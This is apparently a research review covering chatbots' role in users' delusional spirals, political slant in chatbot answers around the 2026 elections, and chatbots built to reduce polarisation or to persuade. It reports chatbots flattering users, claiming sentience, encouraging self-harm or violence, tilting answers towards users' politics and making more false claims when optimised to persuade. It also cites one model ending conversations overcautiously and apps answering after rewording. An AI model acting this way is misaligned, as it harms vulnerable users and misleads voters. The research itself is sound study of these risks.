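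Illness could also lead to heavy chatbot use. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But people who are lonely or distressed may talk to it more. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the existing reports can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

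### What the chat logs add

Full conversation logs at least show who said what first. Moore and colleagues collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, some of them through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages. Where the model is known, most were exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand.

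Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average for more than twice as long as it did after other messages. Romantic messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to send them.

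The chatbots were unreliable in emergencies. After the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. They also encouraged some users who talked about violence, though the paper gives the share as 17% in one place and a third in another.

These percentages describe people whom the researchers selected because something had gone badly wrong. The researchers did not include a comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, and chatbots might flatter those users just as often.

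*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same logs to test whether the chatbots merely echoed their users. It estimated how strongly each delusional message predicts later ones, and how quickly that influence fades. The table gives strength in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for the influence to halve.

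| Direction of influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon fades. The chatbot's influence on the user is weaker at first but lasts longer. Averaged over the conversations, the largest influence was the chatbot's on itself, with its earlier messages roughly tripling the odds that it would later endorse a delusion. Mehta and colleagues' statistical model fitted the logs significantly worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user.

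This is the best evidence so far against the view that users alone make these false beliefs grow, but it isn't proof. The method shows only that one side's messages help to predict the other's. If a conversation turns to faster-than-light travel for an hour, both sides will produce odd statements, and each side's statements will help to predict the other's even if neither persuades the other. The researchers acknowledge that unmeasured causes of this kind could mislead them. An experiment could rule these causes out, but giving people a chatbot designed to encourage delusions would be unethical.

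If a chatbot's own earlier messages keep a delusion going, opening a new conversation should help. But some users worked around this. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations.

### Newer models and the same conversations

A safer way to experiment is to replay old conversations to new models. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages from the logs of 18 people. After each user message, they had a newer model write a reply, which another language model judged. They counted replies as delusional if, for example, the chatbot endorsed a delusion or claimed to be sentient.

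The original replies were delusional 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Much of this gap exists because the researchers deliberately picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o had produced most of the original replies whose source is known, but when the researchers ran it again on the same excerpts, its rate was 50.3%. The fair comparison is between about 50% and 16%, which is still a large reduction.

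Progress was uneven, however. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3%, which was better than GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%, and a version of Grok 4.20 was only 16.2 percentage points below the original replies. Larger models and models that reason before answering were not reliably safer.

Long conversations remained a weakness. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages in front of an excerpt, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Safety tests that use only short conversations will not detect this increase.

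The replay puts new models at a disadvantage, because they have to continue a conversation in which an older chatbot has already misled the user. It also can't show whether a better answer would have ended the spiral or sent the user to a more agreeable product, because the user in the transcript can't respond to the new reply.

For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, in late 2025. The messages came from an invented man who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, but not yet psychotic at first, and who slowly became so. Four trained psychology students rated the replies.

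| Model | First day it described the problem in clinical terms | Days on which it advised stepping away from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

GPT-5.1 Instant identified the problem early but kept offering itself as a source of comfort. Sterna and colleagues also criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating mild early experiences as an illness and trying to end the conversation on the third day. Someone who is only tired and anxious may find this insulting, and can switch to a competitor's chatbot in seconds. Each model had only one conversation, so a second run could change its place in the table. The user's messages were also fixed, so no reply could calm him down.

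A chatbot could instead adjust its replies as the user's condition changes. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language escalated much less when the replies took account of a running score of such language in the user's messages. A company could test such a safeguard ethically, because nobody would receive a chatbot made worse on purpose. It could run an A/B test for several months and count the users in each group who showed signs of psychosis. If the safeguard reduced the number, the chatbot's replies must have been part of the cause. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

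## What chatbots told voters in 2026

Delusional spirals affect a small share of users, while many millions of people occasionally ask a chatbot an ordinary question about politics. Usually nobody has told the chatbot to flatter or persuade them, but its answers could still pull people in different directions. For example, two voters might disagree about the hospital merger, with Dana at −2 and her neighbour at +2 on a scale from −3 (against) to +3 (in favour). If the chatbot gives both of them an answer at 0, it pulls them towards the centre. If it gives both an answer at −1, it pulls them towards its own leaning. If it gives Dana an answer at −1 and her neighbour one at +1, each hears something close to what they already believe.

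Researchers used two elections in 2026, Sweden's in September and the American midterms in November, to check which pattern real chatbots follow. But they mostly measured the chatbots' answers, and an answer that favours one side doesn't necessarily influence the reader.

### How many voters ask

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), a report by Princeton University researchers, cites two surveys whose estimates of the share of American adults who had used AI for election information seem incompatible. The Pew Research Center put it at 8%, and the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center put it at 40%.

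One British survey produced very different figures for political chatbot use, depending on the question and on who was counted. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters, taken just after the general election of July 2024. It found that 9% had used chatbots as a source of political information in the previous four weeks, compared with 54% for television. But 32% of chatbot users had researched politics or current affairs with one before the election, which the British government's AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, converts to 13% of all eligible voters.

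The American figures probably differ for similar reasons. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites Pew's finding that about half of adults use chatbots and 42% of those users search for information with them, so about 21% of adults use chatbots to search for information on any topic. A survey that finds 40% for elections alone has probably counted something broader, such as the AI summaries above search results, or reached people who use AI more than average. About 65% of Americans say they see such summaries at least sometimes, and someone who read one while looking up a candidate might or might not call that using AI. Timing matters too, since Pew published its 8% figure in June, before most voters were comparing candidates.

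People who do ask chatbots may rely heavily on the answers. Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. When he asked whether to discuss his guiding principles, it replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by his criteria. He then explained that he usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from Donald Trump's movement. Other voters told NPR that they use chatbots for minor races that newspapers barely cover. Any influence could be largest in those races, because a voter who has never heard of either candidate has little other information to compare with the answer.

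### The same question with memory on and off

ChatGPT's memory carries details from past conversations into new ones, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. Most audits miss this because they query the model through an API, an interface for software developers that has no record of the user's earlier chats.

The Princeton researchers instead recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races during the last four days of the campaign. A browser extension asked each user's account the same questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to choose in Texas if you care most about the cost of living. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side)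 to +3 (favours the Republican side). Neither was told which answers had used memory.

With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. That is about 0.08 points on the seven-point scale, based on the researchers' estimate that 0.12 standard deviations is roughly a tenth of a point. 19% of answers were at least a point closer to the user's party and 14% were at least a point further away, a net shift of about 5 answers in every 100.

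The original post by the Algorithms+Elections Project, the group that ran the audit, gives two examples. With memory off, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who asked about drug prices received an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and one rated 0 with memory on. But the Michigan answer was one of only two outright recommendations among 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

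Part of the shift can be measured without an AI judge. Turning memory on reduced how often answers to Democrats named the Republican candidate first, from 56% to 48%. For Republicans the change was smaller (59% to 56%) and could be due to chance, as could the whole shift in slant for Republicans. In the reported results, answers to Democrats moved most on voting advice and answers to Republicans moved most on local news. With eight comparisons (two parties and four kinds of question), the chance that at least one would look significant by luck is about one in three, so this pattern needs a second study.

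The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. The 0.10 figure may also understate what personalisation can do. ChatGPT may still see a user's name and approximate location when memory is off. When participants asked it what it knew about them, it mentioned past conversations about politics, elections or government for only 41%, so it apparently had little information for personalising its answers to the other 59%.

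The model's own leaning seems to be much larger than its leaning towards the user. On news questions asked both before and after the election, the answers averaged −0.93 and −0.92, more than ten times the shift of 0.08. But this comparison is uncertain because errors in judging could distort the averages. If the judges place "neutral" a little too far to the right, every answer appears too Democratic. An accurate account of a rally full of false claims may also earn a negative score. Such errors largely cancel out when the same judges compare answers with memory on and off, but they remain in the averages.

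### What changed a week after the vote

The team repeated the audit with 167 users between 11 and 14 November, putting the voting questions in the past tense. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%), up from 0.3% in the earlier audit. Most of the candidates it named were Democrats. It made 17 recommendations in each memory setting. The pull towards the user's party was 0.08 standard deviations, slightly weaker than before and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07).

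Before the election, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. Afterwards, none did. OpenAI may have switched off special rules when the polls closed, or ChatGPT may treat "Who should I have voted for?" as a less sensitive question than "Who should I vote for?" The researchers can't tell which, but in either case the neutrality voters saw in October was partly specific to the run-up to the election. Asking both questions about a past election during the next campaign would help to distinguish between these explanations.

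### Six models on 107 Swedish issues

For Sweden's election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the kind of writing tasks that users set, such as opinion pieces, speeches and social media captions. The study combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks and three framings (neutral, the proposal is a good idea, the proposal is a bad idea), giving 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in all. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text from wholly in favour of the proposal to wholly against it.

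The researchers turned these labels into positions from −2 to +2 and measured the average distance between each model and each of the eight parties in parliament. The table shows three models and four parties, with the parties ordered from left to right.

| | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Mistral | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
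| Grok | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant for any model. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the result in the most reassuring way.

"Middle ground" may be too generous, because the measure can't distinguish a moderate model from a non-committal one. The parties' positions are always −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would therefore be 1 away from a party wherever the party holds a mild view and 2 away wherever it holds a firm one. The party with the most mild views would come out closest, whichever side it took. GPT is close to this case, since on 77 of the 107 issues most of its texts were neutral.

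The "neutral" prompts may not have been neutral either. The example the researchers give asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already specifies the side to take. This could explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue. It would also explain why the five models other than Grok tended to support two politically opposed proposals, introducing a third legal gender (an average of +0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). If so, the models were following their users even when they knew nothing about them beyond the request.

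Grok differed from the other models. It scored in the conservative direction on the third gender (−0.46) and repeal (+1.92), and was more supportive of requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22, compared with −0.03 for the others). Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links this to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views.

Two people were due to check 540 of the classifications by hand, but had not finished when the paper appeared. The models had no conversation history, so the results don't contradict the shift that the Princeton researchers measured. Bruinsma plans to study next how a user's history affects the answers, and then whether the answers affect how people vote.

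### Neutral in one test and left-wing in another

GPT was the most balanced model in Sweden, but in a Washington Post test in June 2026, ChatGPT gave arguments from only one side more often than any other chatbot tested. Business Today reports the rate for each product.

| | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude | 43% | 57% | 0% |
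| Gemini | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| Grok | 40% | 27% | 33% |

ChatGPT's 3% represents a single answer, and every figure in the table is consistent with a test of thirty questions. If there were thirty questions, Claude's 57% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is still far too large to be due to chance.

The two studies used different tasks, model versions and languages, so each result could be right for its own conditions. The political scale also differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American study all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, and suggest that Sweden's politics lie further to the left. For example, a text in favour of public health care is partisan in the United States but ordinary in Sweden.

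Forcing a model to choose produces the most dramatic numbers. Convovo, a research and design studio, asked models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races and forbade them to hedge. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats 97% of the time and agreed with Grok in fewer than 10% of races. These percentages show how consistently a model prefers one party but little about how strongly, because a model that rated every Democrat slightly above every Republican would pick Democrats every time.

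Convovo used the API, but the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question. Its director, Tapan Parikh, replies that the apps answered after simple rewording, and that the models' leanings already affect what they look up. ChatGPT searched more often for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes and crime. This could bias an answer even when it recommends no candidate. It fits the Princeton finding that the slant came from what ChatGPT emphasised, since its tone and the political leaning of its sources hardly changed.

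### What Burn-Murdoch calculated

In March 2026 John Burn-Murdoch argued in the Financial Times that social media is "populist and polarising" and that AI may be the opposite. His article, quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Readers could easily have thought he had tracked people becoming more moderate after talking to chatbots.

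Burn-Murdoch measured the chatbots' answers but assumed their effect on opinions, according to James Rosen-Birch, a critic who describes the method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models act as users and used survey data to tell half of them what to believe. These simulated users discussed political subjects with several chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's answer.

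Applying this formula to Dana and her neighbour, who start 4 points apart, shows how much the assumption does.

| Chatbot's answers | Dana's new opinion | Neighbour's new opinion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to both | −1.6 | +1.6 | 3.2 |
| −1 to both | −1.8 | +1.4 | 3.2 |
| −1 to Dana, +1 to her neighbour | −1.8 | +1.8 | 3.6 |
| Each user's own opinion | −2.0 | +2.0 | 4.0 |
| −3 to Dana, +3 to her neighbour | −2.2 | +2.2 | 4.4 |

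Under the formula, the gap shrinks by a fifth whenever both users hear the same answer, even an extreme one. If a chatbot answered both at −3, Dana would end up at −2.2 and her neighbour at +1.0, again 3.2 apart. The chatbot's answer affects only the direction in which their opinions shift. The users move apart only if the answers they hear are further apart than their own opinions.

Personalisation as large as the Princeton researchers found would hardly matter here. Memory moved the answers to Democrats and Republicans 0.19 standard deviations apart, or about 0.16 points, which would widen the first row's gap from 3.20 to 3.23. The choice of chatbot could matter far more if Dana used ChatGPT, her neighbour used Grok and the apps' answers differed as much as the forced choices did.

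Rosen-Birch's best objection is to the 20% figure. Burn-Murdoch supported it with a study of models instructed to persuade, which is a poor guide to a chatbot answering a question about tariffs. Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. This is less convincing, because the average already includes any shift in the chatbots' answers towards the simulated users' views. However, simulated users don't have months of chat history for a chatbot to remember, so the average may miss sycophancy that depends on it.

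Experiments with people give little support for the 20% figure on political questions. In Rathje and colleagues' work on agreeable chatbots, standard models had no effect on political attitudes, though Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot narrowed differences in personal decisions by about a fifth. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, gives a more general reason for doubt, which is that most people consume little political news and will probably continue to do so. A voter who asks a chatbot one question a month may move less than 20% of the way towards its position.

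Factual beliefs seem easier to shift than opinions. In trials with 2,858 people in Britain, Luettgau and colleagues compared using a chatbot to research political topics with using an ordinary internet search. Both increased political knowledge and reduced belief in misinformation by similar amounts, which is a modest result for chatbots. Anthropic was among the institutions behind the study.

Researchers could test whether the slant in chatbots' answers changes voters' views by adapting an experiment from *PNAS Nexus* in which 1,912 people read either AI or Wikipedia summaries of historical events. Voters would read either their own chatbot's account of a campaign issue or a human-edited one, and report their position on the issue and their feelings about each party before and after reading. Asking them again a month later would show whether any change lasted.

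### Whether reliable answers pay

According to the philosopher Dan Williams, competition should make chatbots more truthful. His March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* builds on a distinction that Matthews draws in *Pro-social media* between technologies that split people's pictures of reality and technologies that bring them closer together. Williams calls social media democratising because it moved influence from experts to the public, and he calls language models a "technocratising force" because they move influence back to experts (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

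Williams argues that social media companies earn money from engagement, and a divisive post can earn as much as an accurate one. AI companies instead compete to sell intelligence to a huge and varied public, including businesses that lose money when an answer is wrong. Partisan or false content would therefore damage their product, as the Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarises the argument. If most people put their questions to a few models that all lean towards expert opinion, their beliefs about the facts should converge. Hvylya reports that Williams considers the thesis highly speculative and bases it mainly on his own use of chatbots. He also accepts that experts can be wrong, and that a public informed by the same few models may hold a narrower range of views.

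Grok is the obvious difficulty for the view that chatbots are under pressure to please both sides. Its owner can apparently put other goals ahead of reaching the widest possible market, and a political slant may itself attract customers. Suppose five chatbots each have a fifth of all customers, and 40% of customers are conservatives. A chatbot that turned openly conservative and lost everyone else would still gain customers if it attracted more than half of the conservatives. If there were only two chatbots, each with half of the customers, the same move would always lose customers, because conservatives make up only 40% of the market. The pressure to please both sides is therefore weaker when more chatbots compete, at least among customers who choose by politics, which businesses presumably don't.

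Yet even Grok gives mostly accurate answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution, according to Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines*. A narrower version of Williams's claim therefore seems to fit the evidence better. Commercial pressure may keep the models' answers similar on questions with a checkable answer, while leaving their owners free to differ on what to emphasise and whom to prefer.

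Chatbots did badly on election officials' deadlines, which can also be checked. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on tests of seven products that the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for a democracy nonprofit. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. For Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

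Claude's result is a problem for Williams's argument because Anthropic depends more on business customers than OpenAI does. Anthropic objected that part of the testing went through its API, where some safeguards may not have been active, but the researchers said a separate comparison with the web version gave similar results. Business customers may not give Anthropic much incentive to get voting information right. A bank that pays for Claude wants correct code and accounts, and it would not cancel its contract because Claude gave a voter in Michigan the wrong registration deadline.

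Advertising would change what the companies are paid for. Perplexity, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had already put adverts into AI products when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test them in the free version of ChatGPT, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* A subscriber pays the same whether she sends five messages a month or five hundred. But if a free chatbot shows one advert with each reply, Dana sees one advert when a single reply settles her question about the merger, and ten when the conversation keeps her worried for ten replies. The company would then have much the same reason as a social media platform to prefer the longer conversation.

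Adverts could also make a company more careful, since few brands want to appear beside political abuse. Nobody appears to have compared chatbots' political answers with and without advertising. OpenAI could do this by withholding adverts from a random group of free users and having outsiders rate the political answers that both groups receive. Comparing free users with subscribers would not isolate the effect of adverts, because subscribers use different models and probably ask different questions.

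## Chatbots built to reduce hostility or to persuade

The chatbots that voters consulted in 2026 were general-purpose products, and any political influence they had was a side effect. Researchers have also built chatbots solely to change how people feel about the other party or what they think about a policy. A few minutes of conversation with one can shift both, but the change in feelings seems to fade sooner than the change in opinions.

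### An ally who disagrees and an opponent who agrees

People from the other party usually disagree with you, so it is hard to tell whether a conversation changed your feelings because of the person's party or their opinions. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used a chatbot to separate the two. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue they cared about and described their view of it. They then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other party and either agreed or disagreed with them.

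People expect allies to agree with them and opponents to disagree. Kim and colleagues predicted that an ally who disagreed or an opponent who agreed would reduce polarisation more. The table compares three of the chatbots with the fourth, an ally who agreed. All figures are points on scales from 0 to 100, and those marked "about" are derived from the published results.

| Chatbot | Warmth towards own party | Warmth towards other party | Affective polarisation | Perceived issue polarisation |
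|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally who disagreed | −2.3 | about +0.9 | −3.1 | −4.6 |
| Opponent who agreed | −1.0 | +4.3 | −5.3 | −9.6 |
| Opponent who disagreed | about −0.7 | +2.3 | −3.0 | about −0.9 |

The two chatbots lowered affective polarisation in different ways. The opponent that agreed with people made them warmer towards the other party, which accounts for about four-fifths of the 5.3-point reduction. The ally that disagreed with them mostly made them cooler towards their own party. Neither chatbot detectably changed people's positions on the issue they discussed.

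The last row fits the theory poorly, because people expect an opponent to disagree, yet this chatbot lowered affective polarisation about as much as the disagreeing ally did. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance, and they suspect that its polite manner explains the rest. But participants answered the question about stance after the conversation, so selecting them by their answers weakens the protection that random assignment gives.

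A larger difficulty is the lack of a neutral group, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels. Without one, the table can't show whether a disagreeing ally reduces polarisation or an agreeing ally increases it.

### Whether cooling towards one's own party is an improvement

The affective polarisation score falls as much when people cool towards their own party as when they warm towards the other. Participants began with average ratings of 74 for their own party and 27 for the other. Someone with those ratings could reach a score of zero by rating both parties at 74 or both at 27, but in the second case they would be no more willing than before to work with their opponents or live next door to them.

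The disagreeing ally did very little to reduce hostility between groups, but participants who talked to it came to see their own party as 5.4 points further from their personal view. A month later the difference was still 3.9 points, and this was the only effect in the main analysis that remained statistically significant. People who know that their party contains dissenters might find it easier to object when its leaders break the rules, or they might just lose interest in politics. The experiment did not find that participants became less tolerant of undemocratic acts by their own side, so for now there is no good reason to count their greater distance from their party as progress.

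The agreeing opponent has a different weakness, which is that it agreed with whatever the participant believed, however rare that belief is in the other party. Suppose only one Republican in twenty shares Dana's view of the hospital merger. A chatbot playing one who does may make her feel closer to Republicans by misleading her about them. Kim and colleagues measured how distant the other party seemed to participants, but did not compare this with its members' actual views.

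Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, did make that comparison. They told a chatbot to answer as a typical member of the other party, and 500 people questioned it for ten minutes about environmental policy. Before and after, participants guessed how the other party would answer questions about buying green products. On a scale from 1 to 5, real Republicans averaged 3.7, or mildly supportive, while Democrats assumed they were opposed. The chatbot's answers averaged 3.1, which understated Republicans' support but was closer to the truth than Democrats' guesses. After the conversation, participants' guesses were 0.39 points more accurate, and they rated the other party 4.3 degrees warmer.

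People's expectations of their opponents are exaggerated, so a realistic portrayal of a typical opponent can contradict them. The experiment with 500 people had no comparison group, but a later one with 679 Democrats did. Those who talked to the "Republican" rated Republicans at 29 degrees, compared with 17 for those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played a video game. Some of this gap may come from the instructions, because only the first group played the part of a non-partisan policy researcher, which could make anyone answer more fairly.

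### Arguing for or against your own view

A chatbot could also give people practice in seeing the other side. In classroom debates, students who argue against their own opinion tend to become less polarised. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also works with a chatbot. The study assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on a subject such as postal voting or oil drilling. Of these, 469 argued with a chatbot that took the side opposite their assigned one, and 58 wrote an essay alone.

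People who defended their own view against the chatbot benefited more than the devil's advocates, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They ended up with more similar opinions of the two sides than the devil's advocates did (a difference of 0.21 SD) and moved further towards the other side on the issue itself (0.20 SD). This is probably because they heard a good case against their view, while the devil's advocates heard a fluent defence of what they already believed. About 17% of the devil's advocates never argued against the chatbot. A cooperative tone helped the devil's advocates but made no significant difference to people defending their own view.

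This is more consistent with Kim and colleagues' results than it first appears. In their experiment, too, the chatbot that backed the user's opinion left people the most polarised, unless it claimed to belong to the other party.

It is less clear whether the chatbot did better than an essay. Among people defending their own view, it reduced the difference between their opinions of the two sides by 0.33 SD more than an essay did, but this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). Among devil's advocates, it had no advantage. Only 58 people wrote essays, too few for the experiment to detect a small benefit either way.

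The improvement among people defending their own view had disappeared when they returned two weeks later, though the second session covered a new subject and so asked about different opponents. Between the sessions, the devil's advocates became slightly more inclined to take other people's perspectives. Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments people produce themselves may take time to influence them. They had not planned this analysis, and the essay group they used for comparison had shrunk to ten people.

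### From conspiracy theories to government policy

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that short conversations with a language model substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effects lasted for two months. In the same year, Tessler and colleagues had a model write statements for groups who disagreed about political questions, and the members tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators.

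A chatbot arguing about an old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of published rebuttals, but in the first days after a shooting there are none. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method on new conspiracy theories. They recruited 472 people after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and 1,042 after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, all of whom suspected a conspiracy. Talking to the chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a chat on another subject, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of known facts. When little was known about Trump's attacker, the chatbot argued less from evidence and more often recommended caution.

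The conversations had mixed effects on beliefs about later events. Two months after the first Trump conversation, participants were less likely to believe that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. But the conversation about Kirk did not change conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later.

Chatbots can change people's minds about policy without correcting a false belief. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest tests so far, in which 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the user.

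Personalised arguments moved opinion by only 0.4 percentage points more than general ones. Instructing chatbots to supply facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than the simple instruction to persuade.

Training for persuasion also worked. The team built a reward model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download the small model, so a campaign with little money could do the same.

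### More claims, and more false ones

The more persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

The evidence suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion, and false claims added nothing beyond their contribution to that total. A model that has to make a great many claims apparently runs short of accurate ones and includes false ones.

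The researchers' estimates for the most persuasive design show how this affects a listener.

| | Average design | Most persuasive design |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims heard | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| Inaccurate claims heard | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The listener hears about three times as many true claims and seven times as many false ones. Whether she ends up better informed depends on which claims she remembers.

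This trade-off is milder than the one in El and Zou's contests, where training on an audience's choices increased misbehaviour. Here the reward model made the downloadable models only about 2 points less accurate. The instruction to use facts and OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o reduced accuracy more.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 written conversations to test whether skilled people could persuade as well as the models. The listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the issues themselves, and had paid time to prepare.

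| Human persuaders | Change in listeners' opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement could be due to chance.

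AI's advantage came from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and pace, the two sides tied, and the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The result comes from written chat, which favours a fast writer, and the rules stopped people from pasting in prepared text. Nobody has shown that AI would beat a good canvasser in face-to-face conversation.

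AI was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to donate. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

False claims changed listeners' minds about as much as true ones, and how much listeners thought the speaker had made up was almost unrelated to how much the speaker had actually made up. Accuracy therefore depends mainly on whoever builds and instructs the chatbot.

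### The same ability can calm or inflame

Suppose one party's voters average 35 on a 100-point scale of support for the hospital merger, the other party's voters average 65, and a conversation with a chatbot moves people 10 points in whichever direction the chatbot's owner chooses.

- A civic group presents each side with the other's arguments. The averages become 45 and 55, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10.
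- The government argues for the merger to everyone. The averages become 45 and 75, and the gap stays at 30.
- Each party sends its own chatbot to its own voters. The averages become 25 and 75, and the gap grows to 50.

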